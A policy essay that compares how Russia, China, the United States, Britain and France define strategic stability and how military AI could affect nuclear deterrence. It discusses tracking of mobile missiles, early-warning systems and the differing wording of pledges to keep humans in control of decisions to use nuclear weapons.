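Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine lists ten military dangers that nuclear deterrence is meant to counter, four more than the 2020 version, according to a Belfer Center comparison. The new ones are the creation or expansion of alliances, attempts to cut off part of Russia's territory, attacks on environmentally hazardous sites, and large military exercises near Russia's borders.

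None of the additions is a technology, although AI advanced quickly between 2020 and 2024. They seem to come from the war in Ukraine and the confrontation with NATO. Unmanned weapons are the closest thing to AI on either list. The 2020 item covered only aircraft, but the 2024 version covers unmanned combat vehicles "of various basing modes", which could also include drones at sea and on land.

AI could matter more for another part of the principles, which lists the conditions in which Russia might use nuclear weapons. Both versions include an attack on critical state or military sites that would disrupt a nuclear response. The principles don't specify the means of attack, so an AI-run cyber operation against Russia's command network could qualify, as a missile strike would.

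Russia may also use nuclear weapons if it receives "reliable" information that ballistic missiles are on their way. In 2024 Putin added a similar condition for a massive launch of aircraft, cruise missiles and drones that cross the border. Neither version of the doctrine defines "reliable". If software sorts the radar signals, somebody has to decide how far to trust it, perhaps within minutes. Both versions leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to the president, but neither specifies what a machine may do before he decides.

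Russian diplomats have made this broad view of strategic stability a demand in talks with the United States. Under the 2016 Foreign Policy Concept, further nuclear cuts must take into account "all factors affecting global strategic stability, without exception". PIR Center calls this an almost traditional refrain. In 2011, Sergey Lavrov gave the UN a list of such factors: missile defence, long-range conventional weapons, weapons in space and imbalances in conventional forces.

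Officials have said little about whether AI belongs on it. Sergei Ryabkov, the deputy foreign minister responsible for arms control, was asked at a Moscow conference whether Russia could ensure its nuclear security in an era of competition over AI. According to a Reuters report on the WDEZ website, he answered that Russia's earlier work on nuclear deterrence would keep it secure "for decades to come". He was probably thinking of new weapons as well as old ones, since at another event he praised Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone, and Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, according to the state news agency TASS.

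If Russia is confident that these weapons can get past any defence, it has less reason to worry about AI. But officials have a reason to sound confident in public. Russian experts are more direct about AI. Stefanovich (2025), for instance, includes it among disruptive technologies and argues that the collapse of arms control has made technology crucial to strategic stability.

### Does the wide definition work?

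The best argument for the wide definition is that conventional missiles and missile defences, on the ground or in orbit, can threaten a nuclear second strike. A treaty that counted only nuclear warheads would leave out both. McDowell adds that missile defences needn't work well today to matter, because Russian leaders will react to what they think the systems might do in the future.

The case is weaker for two items on the 2025 list, alliance expansion and nuclear sharing. Adding a member to an alliance affects second-strike capability only through the weapons that others then station there. Nuclear sharing may make a regional war more likely to turn nuclear, but bombs on allied aircraft would be a poor choice for a surprise attack on Russia's whole arsenal because aircraft are slow and Russia would probably see them coming.

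The main argument against the wide definition is that nobody could use it to check whether a state was complying. Under the military condition in the 2016 statement, a state harms stability if it takes steps that others may perceive as a threat and feel forced to counter, so each government decides for itself what counts as a threat. Washington could object to Poseidon or to China's growing arsenal on the same grounds that Moscow and Beijing cite against Golden Dome, and the statement contains no test for deciding who is right.

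The two governments have also applied the definition selectively. Two years after Russia annexed Crimea, Putin signed the commitment to respect the UN Charter's rules on the use of force, and he later ordered the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The 2025 statement does not list any Russian or Chinese action as a threat to stability.

Russian and Chinese statements about nuclear weapons stationed abroad have also changed. In 2019 the two governments called for nuclear-armed states to return all such weapons to their own territory. In 2023 Putin announced that Russia had moved some of its nuclear weapons to Belarus. Russia's 2024 principles provide for central command over weapons "located outside the territory of the Russian Federation", but still list rivals' deployments in non-nuclear states as a danger. The 2025 Russian-Chinese statement criticised nuclear sharing but did not repeat the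 call for the weapons' return.

A list of named weapons can't settle such disputes, because a weapon's effects can depend on who owns it and what the other side has. Russia lists hypersonic weapons, which can manoeuvre at very high speed, as a danger when a rival has them. But *Nuclear Weapons*, a Russian expert's chapter on arms control, argues that they can strengthen strategic stability by getting through missile defences. Both claims can be true because, as in Schelling's account, stability depends on whether a weapon can destroy the other side's launchers or only guarantees retaliation. Unlike the 2016 conditions, the 1990 test reflects this difference.

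Moscow and Beijing reply that the narrow definition is biased too. The United States is strong in accurate conventional weapons and missile defence, so limits on nuclear arms alone would restrain the weapons its rivals depend on and leave its own advantages untouched. Putin and Xi made this point in 2016, when they accused some countries of refusing to discuss the weapons that gave them a decisive military advantage. Cameron's history of START gives the complaint some support, because the limits it describes fell mostly on the Soviet force. In 2025 the two governments added that preventing crises should take priority over attempts to "manage" them, which implies that limits on launchers achieve little while the causes of war remain.

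Defenders of the narrow definition can answer that it already covers conventional missiles and missile defences when these threaten a state's ability to retaliate. On the causes of war, they can repeat Acton's reply to Wohlstetter and other critics that removing the pressure to strike first is worthwhile whatever started the conflict. The Americans also can't claim that they want to count only what is easy to count, because PIR Center finds that their understanding of strategic stability also broadened in the 2010s, and Washington's objections to New START were about what the treaty left out.

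The dispute confuses the question of which weapons and technologies can affect stability with the question of what condition everyone is trying to preserve. On the first, Russia and China are largely right that the list is long. On the second, the 1990 answer is better because two rivals can at least argue about it with evidence. Negotiators could accept a long list of factors and still ask whether each one makes a first strike more tempting or gives a rival reason to build more weapons.

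"Without exception" also seems more of a bargaining position than a firm condition. New START did not limit missile defences, but Russia still offered to keep to the treaty's limits. Ryabkov told TASS that the offer "would set the right course for further efforts to maintain strategic stability". In 2026 China joined Russia in crediting the treaty with helping to preserve stability. The two governments also make a large exception for China's arsenal. According to Al-Monitor (2026), Ryabkov said in Beijing in February 2026 that Russia supported China's position on arms control, which keeps that arsenal out of three-way talks.

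Moscow may still not settle for a narrow agenda next time. In May, Ryabkov said that talks on strategic stability were "closed" unless Washington significantly changed its position (Aris, 2026, *Moscow has closed the Ukraine ceasefire dialogue with the US*).

When applied to AI, the wide definition covers too much and leaves out the most important case, which is software that could find Russian or Chinese mobile missiles. Such software would put nuclear weapons at risk, but neither government has mentioned it in any of the four joint statements. The definition does cover activities that pose no such risk. If Russia and the United States both promised not to let AI undermine strategic stability, Russia could object to AI-written political messages aimed at Russian voters, because its doctrine treats such use of information technology as a danger to stability. It could also object to software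 that analyses commercial satellite images for Ukraine. China could argue that American limits on AI chip exports are a coercive measure of the kind the 2016 statement opposes.

One possible reason is that the 2025 list covers things that the United States and its allies do, and that Russia and China either don't do or do on a smaller scale. The Arms Control Association points out, for example, that Russia and China both have missile defences but neither has announced plans for a large system to protect its whole territory. All three countries are developing military AI, however, so if Russia and China called AI tracking destabilising, they would have to explain their own programmes.

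## China's position papers on military AI

China has written more about AI and strategic stability alone than with Russia. In December 2021 Li Song, China's ambassador for disarmament, submitted a position paper on military AI to a Geneva conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons. It was China's first paper on the subject and the first of its kind under that treaty, according to *Proposal made to limit military use of AI tech* (Zhao, 2021).

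The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) covers eight areas, from law and ethics to international cooperation, and gives strategic security one sentence. China asks countries, "especially major countries", to develop military AI prudently and to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". It also asks them to prevent deeper strategic miscalculation, loss of strategic mutual trust, escalation of conflicts, and damage to "global strategic balance and stability", a phrase it does not define.

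### Four harms and their causes

Each of the four is a claim that some use of AI would cause some harm, but the sentence doesn't specify which use. Chinese specialists have been more explicit, especially Cai Cuihong of Fudan University, whose 2019 essay sets out five ways AI could affect stability.

Miscalculation means that a government misreads what its rival is doing or can do. The position paper only asserts that AI could make this worse. Cai's *The shaping of strategic stability by artificial intelligence* gives an example in which hackers interfere with a reconnaissance drone, causing it to crash or explode, and the country it was watching mistakes this for an attack. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports a more dangerous version that a group of American and Chinese experts described in September 2026. If an AI system interfered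 with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have minutes to decide whether the other government had attacked.

China also gives no reason for its claim that military AI reduces trust between governments. It writes that regulating military AI would promote trust, which is the same claim in reverse. Cai argues that because nobody can predict how a rival's AI will perform in war, governments suspect each other and share less information, which gives them more reason for suspicion.

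The position paper implies that AI could cause escalation if a machine went on fighting after its commanders wanted to stop. It calls for weapons to stay under human control, with people able to suspend them at any time, and warns against the "premature use" of technologies with serious consequences. Cai describes three other ways AI could lead to escalation. It could help conventional weapons threaten nuclear forces, so that the target feels it must use its nuclear weapons before losing them, which is crisis instability in the narrow sense. Unmanned weapons could make leaders more willing to use force because they risk fewer of their own soldiers. And a rival could mistake the purpose of an AI operation.

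The claim about "strategic balance and stability" has the most support, because the same sentence includes a likely cause, the pursuit of absolute military advantage. If one country gained such an advantage, others could no longer count on their ability to retaliate. But China doesn't explain how AI would provide it, or how large an advantage must be to count as absolute. Balance and stability also don't always occur together. A country with a few well-hidden missiles may have a stable relationship with a much stronger rival. Two equal forces of silo-based missiles that each carry ten warheads are balanced but unstable.

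The vagueness is partly excusable because this treaty deals with conventional weapons. Still, no government could use the sentence to decide which of its own AI programmes to stop.

### What the later texts added

In July 2022 China (2022) submitted a second paper, mainly about autonomous weapons. It repeated the call to govern military AI and linked it to the Global Security Initiative, Beijing's broad programme for international security. In its next text, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025), submitted to the United Nations in April 2025, China warned against seeking absolute military advantage "through AI" and undermining other countries' legitimate security interests. It still listed miscalculation among its concerns and added an arms race in AI, but did not mention strategic stability.

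In November 2025, China published its first white paper on arms control for 20 years. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025) uses the term about a dozen times, again without defining it. China comes closer to describing a mechanism when it writes that missile defence and the military use of space, cyberspace and AI are "reshaping the traditional strategic offense-defense dynamic". American and Soviet negotiators left this problem open in 1990. The paper does not name AI tracking or any other use of AI that would shift the balance between offence and defence.

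In the two earlier texts, the language about absolute advantage was a rule for every country. The white paper's chapter on AI has no such rule. Instead, China accuses "a certain country", plainly the United States, of seeking "absolute strategic superiority" through its arms build-up and alliances. China promises that it "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race", and adds that it will develop military AI according to its own security needs. Other governments can't check this promise because China does not explain how it distinguishes modernisation from an arms race.

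China justified human control as a way to prevent "unauthorized actions" by weapons, a reason it had not given in 2021. The Chinese text is also stricter than the official English translation, which omits the words "at all times" from the requirement for human control, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*. But China did not repeat its 2021 demand that people be able to suspend a weapon at any moment.

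The most serious gap is that the chapters on nuclear weapons and AI do not mention each other's subject. In the nuclear chapter, China reports that it is improving early warning, command and control, rapid response, and its missiles' ability to survive an attack and get through defences, all of which could involve AI. The AI chapter omits Xi Jinping's agreement with Joe Biden a year earlier that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

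### Survival instead of equal numbers

Chinese specialists define strategic stability in two ways. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*, an essay by a Chinese technical expert, describes a holistic school and a reductionist one. The holistic school uses the term for overall stability between nations, in which nuclear weapons are one factor among many, while the reductionists use it in a narrow nuclear sense. The reductionists take part in most of the nuclear dialogues, but the holistic view has more influence among diplomats. That probably helps explain why the official papers use the term so loosely. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found the two senses so different that it gave them separate names, "political stability" for what Chinese leaders mean and "nuclear stability" for the narrow concept.

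Cai belongs mostly to the holistic school. She argues that Cold War stability has grown into "complex strategic stability", which includes conventional forces, economic ties and many more countries. Her survey of AI's effects therefore also covers industrial productivity and care for the elderly. This makes the concept hard to use, since almost any application of AI would affect stability in some way.

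But Cai discusses nuclear forces with a precision that the official papers lack. She expects AI tracking to hurt China and Russia most, because they rely primarily on mobile land-based missiles. She thinks the technology is still extremely difficult to develop.

Wu Riqiang, now at Tsinghua University, works in the narrower tradition. In *Certainty of Uncertainty*, Wu (2013) argued that China could deter the United States with a small arsenal that might not survive an attack. Deterrence rested on "first strike uncertainty", the probability that an attacker will suffer nuclear retaliation after trying to destroy every weapon. China did not need to match American numbers, or even be certain of retaliating, as long as no American president could be confident of destroying every Chinese weapon.

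A hypothetical example shows how AI could change this. Suppose a country has 20 launchers and its rival has a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying all 20 is 0.95 to the power of 20, or about 36 per cent, so there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one survives. Better tracking then raises the rival's chance of destroying each one to 99 per cent.

| Launchers | Chance of destroying each one | Chance that at least one survives |
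|---|---|---|
| 20 | 95% | 64% |
| 20 | 99% | 18% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The country now needs about five times as many launchers to restore the earlier level of doubt. This calculation assumes that each launcher's survival is independent of the others', which overstates the defender's chances because a breakthrough in tracking might expose many launchers at once.

Wu used history, rather than a calculation, to judge how much uncertainty is enough, and concluded that China's adversaries believed it could retaliate once it had missiles that could reach them and were to some degree mobile and hidden. Hiding missiles can work very well. During the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition carried out 1,460 strikes against Iraq's Scud missiles, and there is no evidence that it destroyed a single mobile launcher. Chinese missiles were easier targets in some ways. A launch unit for the DF-21, a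 medium-range missile, needed six vehicles, and Chinese missiles could fire only from sites surveyed in advance. Both constraints would make the missiles easier to find with software that searches satellite images for patterns.

China, which had relied on concealing its nuclear weapons, has since also built more of them. *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (Wu, 2025) cites estimates that its stockpile grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025, and that it is building 320 missile silos. The white paper presents nuclear modernisation as a contribution to global strategic stability. This is partly right under the narrow definition, because a more survivable Chinese force reduces the temptation to strike it first. But the build-up also creates arms race instability, because American strategists are responding with plans for more warheads of their own.

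The silos could also bring a new risk. Wu's 2013 article lists launching silo-based missiles on warning of an attack as one way to guarantee retaliation, but calls it dangerous because of false alarms. If China ever used its silos this way, the reliability of any AI in its early-warning system would matter a great deal.

### Why China distrusts transparency

American and Soviet negotiators treated openness as stabilising. They exchanged the coordinates of their missile sites and banned concealment that would hinder verification. The same information would help an attacker against a country that depends on first strike uncertainty. For a long time China would not even reveal how many weapons it had, a practice the Brookings author calls "quantitative ambiguity". A rival that has found 20 launchers can't plan a disarming strike with confidence if there may be 30.

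Wu adds that concealment can make both sides cautious, because each knows its own weaknesses but tends to overestimate the other's ability to retaliate. Cai, however, suggests that AI tracking might build trust by making military activity more transparent. Wu's reasoning is more convincing where arsenals are unequal, because only the stronger side can safely be transparent.

In Wu's account, the test ban talks reinforced this caution because Chinese leaders learned from them that the superpowers propose limits once they have what they need. When China signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, the United States had carried out 1,050 nuclear tests and China 45, and the treaty would freeze that gap. Chinese arms control policy has therefore prioritized building up forces and keeping them secret over reassuring rivals.

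In the white paper, China states as a principle that transparency should be voluntary and that openness about "intentions and policies" matters most. Its main example is its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. China's promise not to race in AI is the same kind of transparency. Cai's essay raises a good objection to it: great powers' intentions are "almost impossible to verify" when they distrust each other.

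Wu also has reservations about the tradition, and thinks China should start to treat risk reduction as a shared interest as its arsenal grows. But Wu expects Chinese strategists to accept this only once they believe their forces would survive a first strike. Wu thinks Washington could help by limiting its missile defences and accepting that it is vulnerable to Chinese retaliation. AI tracking would make it harder for China to become confident that its forces would survive, so it could delay the talks that might address such tracking.

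### How American analysts read the texts

Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, cites the four harms in the 2021 paper as evidence that Beijing recognises dangers that also worry Washington. Lonergan sees an opening for confidence-building measures, but notes that China also considers AI a risk to the Communist Party's rule. This reading is fair but somewhat generous, because the sentence that lists the harms also warns against seeking absolute advantage, and the white paper leaves little doubt that China suspects the United States of seeking it.

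Robert Rust, an analyst at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, read the white paper in Chinese. In *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control*, Rust (2025) argues that China's secrecy about its weapons need not be a bad sign, and that sudden openness might even mean it was giving up its defensive posture. Rust also thinks that greater confidence in its arsenal could make Beijing more willing to take voluntary steps. One obstacle is that American officials usually want ways to manage a crisis, whereas China puts prevention first, as in its 2025 statement with Russia.

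Other Americans give more weight to what China leaves out. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, points to continuing uncertainty about why China is expanding its nuclear forces, which a missile test in the Pacific in July 2026 highlighted. But it considers the overlap between AI and nuclear weapons a more promising subject for agreement than most other subjects in either field.

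Saalman (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk*, the collection that includes Cai's essay, examines China's weapons as well as its statements. Saalman infers from China's interest in swarms of unmanned craft that China fears a fast, precise American strike on its command system and arsenal. The collection's working definition of strategic stability covers this fear, because it requires countries to be confident that adversaries cannot undermine their nuclear deterrent by nuclear or any other means. A government could apply this definition to AI tracking, and it does not require equal arsenals.

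Washington might still refuse such a definition, because it would mean accepting that China can always retaliate. According to the Brookings paper, American officials have never accepted this, partly because they fear that a China sure of its deterrent would take more risks with conventional forces. The paper identifies no major obstacle to a narrower agreement that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons. Such an agreement would still let both countries develop the tracking software that most threatens a small arsenal.

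## American, British and French doctrine and the promise of human control

The United States, Britain and France all promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of their nuclear weapons, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on a shorter version of that promise in November 2024. One of the most detailed versions is in an American policy document that uses the term "strategic stability" seven times but never mentions AI.

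### Strategic stability in American policy

The US Defense Department sets out nuclear policy in Nuclear Posture Reviews. Acton found that the 2010 review did not define stability. In the 2018 review, the first Trump administration wrote that the United States needed "flexible, adaptable and resilient" nuclear capabilities, partly to "promote strategic stability", according to DefenceTalk. In that sentence American weapons produce stability, whereas in the 1990 statement it depended on both sides' forces.

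In the U.S. Department of Defense's *Nuclear Posture Review* (2018), the United States also reserved the right to answer some non-nuclear attacks with nuclear weapons, including attacks on its nuclear command and warning systems. An AI-run cyber operation against those systems could therefore qualify as such an attack, much as it could under Russian doctrine. The review lists "unanticipated technological breakthroughs" among the uncertainties in nuclear planning, wording close to the phrase Bush and Gorbachev had used.

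The Biden administration did not define strategic stability either, but it applied the narrow sense fairly consistently. The U.S. Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022) explains that the United States keeps only one warhead on each land-based missile, "thereby reducing adversary incentive to launch a first strike". The 1990 statement used the same reasoning. The review also rejects proposals to take these missiles off alert because doing so could give an adversary more reason to attack in a crisis.

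The 2022 review comes closest to addressing AI in its list of planned improvements to nuclear command and control, which includes better warning and attack assessment and "advanced decision support technology". Both could involve AI.

### The 2026 strategy review

The second Trump administration has not published a nuclear posture review. Elbridge Colby, the under secretary of defense for policy, told senators in March 2026 that he had no plans for a formal one and considered the 2018 policy on when to use nuclear weapons "very good". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *U.S. Won't Update Nuclear Posture Review* (2026) also reports that the National Defense Strategy, released that January, commits the administration to focus on "strategic stability", deconfliction and de-escalation with China. The strategy does not mention China's nuclear forces, so it seems to use the term in a sense closer to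 Warner's second level, the absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers.

The Pentagon is instead carrying out a "nuclear strategy review", which it will not publish. Colby, who co-edited the 2013 collection of essays on strategic stability, previewed the review on 5 August 2026 at a conference in Omaha, Nebraska. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon wants 'expanding options' for nuclear weapons, officials say* (2026), he feared a mass attack on the United States less than a regional war in which someone used a few nuclear weapons. He wanted "rationally employable, limited options" for such a war. Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, takes this to mean more types of tactical nuclear weapons, which have shorter ranges and smaller yields.

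Colby's comments about larger weapons are the part of the speech most relevant to strategic stability. American forces have long had the task of "damage limitation", which means destroying enough of an enemy's nuclear weapons that it cannot retaliate effectively. NBC News reported that the review would put less emphasis on this task. Colby said that since the United States and China both have nuclear weapons, "nobody's going to be in a position where they can absolutely dominate". Liang points out that this comes close to recognising that each country is vulnerable to the other, which Washington has traditionally refused to recognise.

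If that became policy, it would address part of China's worry about AI. Software that finds mobile missiles threatens a small arsenal chiefly because the country that owns the software might use it for damage limitation. If the United States stopped preparing to disarm China, it would have less use for such software. But it's too early to conclude that this is happening. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment told Breaking Defense that Washington was only putting off the problem of limiting damage from Russia and China at the same time, and would keep up its capabilities against each. Congress has also ordered the Pentagon to plan for adding warheads to its land-based missiles. Adding them would undo the arrangement that the 2022 review called stabilising.

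Under Warner's first level, any plan for limited first use would be destabilising, whereas under Acton's definition it would depend on the motive. Colby and Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, did not make clear whether the new weapons were for starting a nuclear exchange or answering one. Correll argued that more of them would make an adversary less likely to use its own, and that a variety of launchers would create "ambiguity" about what was in the region. That ambiguity could cause trouble if the adversary relied on AI to track the launchers, because a system trained to recognise a type of launcher might not be able to tell whether the missile it carried was nuclear. START's negotiators had the same problem with ship-based cruise missiles.

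The published accounts of the speech report no remarks about AI. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp (2026) wrote that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was more interested in using AI for planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Correll's command gave a different impression in March 2026, when its commander said AI was "now integral" to its mission, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). These accounts are compatible if the command uses AI mostly to interpret large amounts of data. But AI used this way could still influence a nuclear decision without anyone connecting it to a weapon.

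### Britain and France

Britain deliberately leaves unclear when, how and on what scale it would use nuclear weapons. French doctrine has long allowed for a single nuclear strike as a final warning before a much larger one. The warning strike fits Acton's distinction almost exactly, because it is meant to restore deterrence and France might order it without expecting an imminent nuclear attack.

Both governments signed a 2022 statement by the leaders of the P5, the five nuclear-weapon states under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The leaders promised to strengthen stability and prevent an arms race, but again did not define stability.

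Britain addressed nuclear weapons in its June 2022 defence AI strategy, before the joint paper with its allies. France has relied on that paper for its position on AI, and cited it again in its national report to the 2026 Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, under a heading about control and the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### How Washington and Moscow describe each other's AI

American and Russian officials have said much more about AI as a field of competition than as a nuclear problem. Researchers compared American documents and speeches from 2014 to February 2023 with Russian ones from 2017 to February 2023. They searched official websites and, for Russia, three news agencies for the term "artificial intelligence", then interpreted how officials described the technology and their rivals. They assumed that AI's effect on stability depends partly on what governments believe about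 it, and used a definition of strategic stability close to Warner's second level.

In 2014, the American defence secretary, Chuck Hagel, warned that Russia and China were "trying to close the technology gap". Two years later, the deputy defence secretary, Robert Work, linked the two countries' advances to "crisis instability". Under Trump and then Biden, officials increasingly described a contest between democratic and authoritarian values, with China as the main opponent.

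Russian officials presented AI as a matter of great-power status, and later of sovereignty and survival. Putin said in 2019 that whoever secured a monopoly in AI would rule the world. In December 2020 he said it was "very important" to neutralise threats from military AI in the world's leading armed forces. Russian officials rarely criticised China in their statements, and identified the United States and NATO as the danger.

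The researchers concluded that each government had built up the other's AI as a threat, and that the resulting statements fed a cycle of misperception. The quotations support the first conclusion well but are weaker evidence of a cycle, because the study does not trace any weapons programme on one side to a statement on the other. Officials also have reasons to exaggerate a rival's progress, such as winning larger budgets.

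The study also finds that Washington's idea of strategic stability widened to include democratic values. But the passages it quotes as evidence are mostly about the "international order" or technological leadership. They show that Americans had broader worries about AI, which is not quite the same as redefining strategic stability.

Even so, both sides often worried about what a rival might do with AI in general, and seldom about a particular system. The researchers recommended that all nuclear powers be more open about their commitments to human control, but doubted that this would achieve much while Russia was at war in Ukraine.

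### The wording of the pledge

In 2021 a commission advising the US government on AI recommended that the main nuclear powers affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists the promises that followed.

Britain promised in June 2022 that, however it used AI in its strategic systems, "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times". In August the United States, Britain and France committed themselves, in a joint paper to that year's Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their sovereign decisions on using nuclear weapons. In its posture review that October, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying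 out the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

In May 2024 Paul Dean, an arms control official at the State Department, told reporters that the United States had made a "clear and strong commitment" to keep humans in control. He wanted China and Russia to do the same, as Thubron reported in *US seeks assurance from China and Russia*. Six months later, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

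Congress wrote its own version into the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025. The act makes it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement that people take "positive human actions" to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

These phrases commit governments to different things. Under the Pentagon's 2012 definition, a human is "in the loop" of a weapon system if a person must select and authorise specific targets. A human "on the loop" only supervises and can stop the machine. "Human control" might cover both arrangements. Britain's "political control" specifies whose control matters, which suggests that control by an officer with a launch key would not be enough. "Decision to use" is the narrowest because it covers only the moment of decision.

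| Text | Information before the decision | The decision itself | Carrying it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| British AI strategy, June 2022 | Unclear | Yes | Probably |
| American, British and French paper, August 2022 | Yes, if critical | Yes | Yes, if critical |
| US posture review, October 2022 | Yes, if critical | Yes, by the president | Yes, if critical |
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | No | Yes | Unclear |
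| US defence act, fiscal year 2025 | No | Assumes the president decides | Yes |

The text China agreed to therefore omits the most demanding part of the Western promise, human involvement in the information leaders receive. Neither government has publicly explained why. China may have objected to the longer wording, or the two sides may have wanted a single unambiguous sentence.

In its May 2026 report to the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference, the Trump administration kept the promise on information but dropped the words "all actions critical to". It promised to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions". The change could broaden the pledge, because it no longer covers only critical actions. It could also weaken the pledge, because one person somewhere in the process might now be enough.

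Russia did not join the Biden-Xi statement, but it stated in its report to the 2026 conference that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in nuclear matters (unofficial translation). A "decisive role" is vaguer than any of the Western phrases.

### What the pledge rules out

Every version rules out a machine that detects an attack, decides to retaliate and launches without any person taking part.

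A "dead hand", a system that launches automatically if an attack destroys the government, is a harder case. Under the Biden-Xi wording, a president who switched one on could argue that a human made the decision in advance. The American law seems to exclude such a system, because nobody takes a positive action when it launches. British practice also allows for a decision made in advance, but a human still has to carry it out. Each prime minister writes letters to the commanders of the missile submarines, who are to open them and act on them if an attack has destroyed the government.

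Warning systems are harder still. The U.S. Department of Defense's 2022 review lists five functions of nuclear command and control: detecting and characterising an attack, planning, conferring about the decision, receiving and executing the president's orders, and managing forces. The Biden-Xi text clearly applies only to the decision that results from conferring. An AI system could produce the warning, estimate the attack's size and rank the options, and the president's choice would still count as human control.

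The longer Western wording should prevent some of this, since a false warning can be critical to a decision. But each government decides for itself which actions are "critical". It is also unclear what "human in the loop" means for a radar network. The Pentagon's definition is about approving targets, whereas an analyst watching a warning system approves a judgement about whether an attack is happening. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2025) finds limited clarity about what governments mean by terms such as "human in the loop" and "human control".

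Even a strict reading would leave a large risk. People under pressure may trust a machine's output more than their own judgement, a tendency known as automation bias, or they may distrust it and hesitate when it is right. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) argue that governments should therefore limit the probability of an accidental launch and let each country decide how to meet that limit. They borrow the idea from civil nuclear power. By 1986 American regulators had set a goal that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. For an accidental nuclear launch, Saltini and Pan suggest a limit of one in ten million per year.

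An analyst would estimate how often an error occurs and multiply that by the chance that each safeguard fails to stop it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI warning system reports a false attack once every ten years. Other sensors fail to expose one in 1,000 of these errors, officers miss one in 100 of the rest, and the president acts on any warning that gets through. The chance of an accidental launch is one in a million per year, ten times the suggested limit. If the officers come to trust the system and miss half of the errors that reach them, the risk rises to one in 20,000 per year. A human is in the loop in both cases, so both governments could truthfully say they had kept their promise.

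The proposal has serious problems. Nobody has good figures for how often a president's advisers would miss such an error, and the safeguards may not fail independently, because a convincing false alarm could mislead the other sensors and the officers together. Saltini and Pan concede that such methods are limited in assessing human factors, and that governments may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence. A rival also couldn't check the calculation. The example still shows why the presence of a human is a poor measure of safety.

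The pledge also leaves out most of the ways AI could affect strategic stability. *Averting AI Armageddon*, a 2025 study by the American defence research centre CNAS, argues that the risk from any use of AI related to nuclear weapons depends on three factors: the role of humans, whether the AI is a single point of failure, and whether it favours attack or defence. The pledge deals only with the first. A government could keep every version of the pledge and still build software to find a rival's mobile missile launchers, as long as a person decided whether to fire at them.

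### Is the promise too easy?

A common objection is that governments give up nothing by making the pledge, because none of them wants a machine to start a nuclear war. This is largely true of the United States. In the 2022 review, the U.S. Department of Defense describes forces that can absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards, and expects time for "full deliberation" in the most plausible scenarios. The United States therefore gives up little by promising that the president will decide.

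The promise is even easier to make because it is hard to verify. An inspector can't easily tell from outside whether software gives advice or triggers a launch, and a government could change the software after the inspection. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) recommends managing the risk through self-imposed limits because an international agreement would be so hard to verify. The pledge is best understood as a limit of this kind. An American official can cite it against a proposal to automate part of the command system, even if Beijing can't check the result.

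Another answer to the objection is that an easy promise can be a starting point. Scharre and Depp call China's agreement a "valuable first step" but think much work remains. So far the nuclear powers have done little of it. In September 2026, Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* noted that they still had no agreed definitions or ways to hold anyone to account. It called for a formal commitment, and for technical talks on "firebreaks" that would stop an AI system from taking steps towards nuclear escalation.

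The objection is weakest where a government doubts that it could retaliate. Such doubts lay behind the Soviet Perimeter system and the wargame teams' "dead hand" orders. When such a government promises human control, it gives up a real option to automate retaliation, especially if the promise covers carrying out an order as well as deciding to give it. Better AI tracking by a rival would make that option more tempting. American tracking software could therefore make it harder for Russia or China to keep the promise, while the United States gives up very little by making it.

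## What states told the United Nations about AI and stability

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly asked every government what opportunities and challenges military AI creates for international peace and security. Many states replied, including India and Pakistan, whose views on AI get less attention than those of the larger powers. Their replies can be compared because they answer the same question.

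The request came in the UN General Assembly's resolution *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2024), which passed by 159 votes to 2 with 5 abstentions, according to the Assembly's voting record. Its preamble mentions possible effects on "international security and stability", including an arms race, miscalculation, a lower threshold for conflict, escalation, and the spread of the technology to non-state groups. It doesn't mention strategic stability or define AI. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, acknowledges on its web page *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* that AI has no universally agreed definition.

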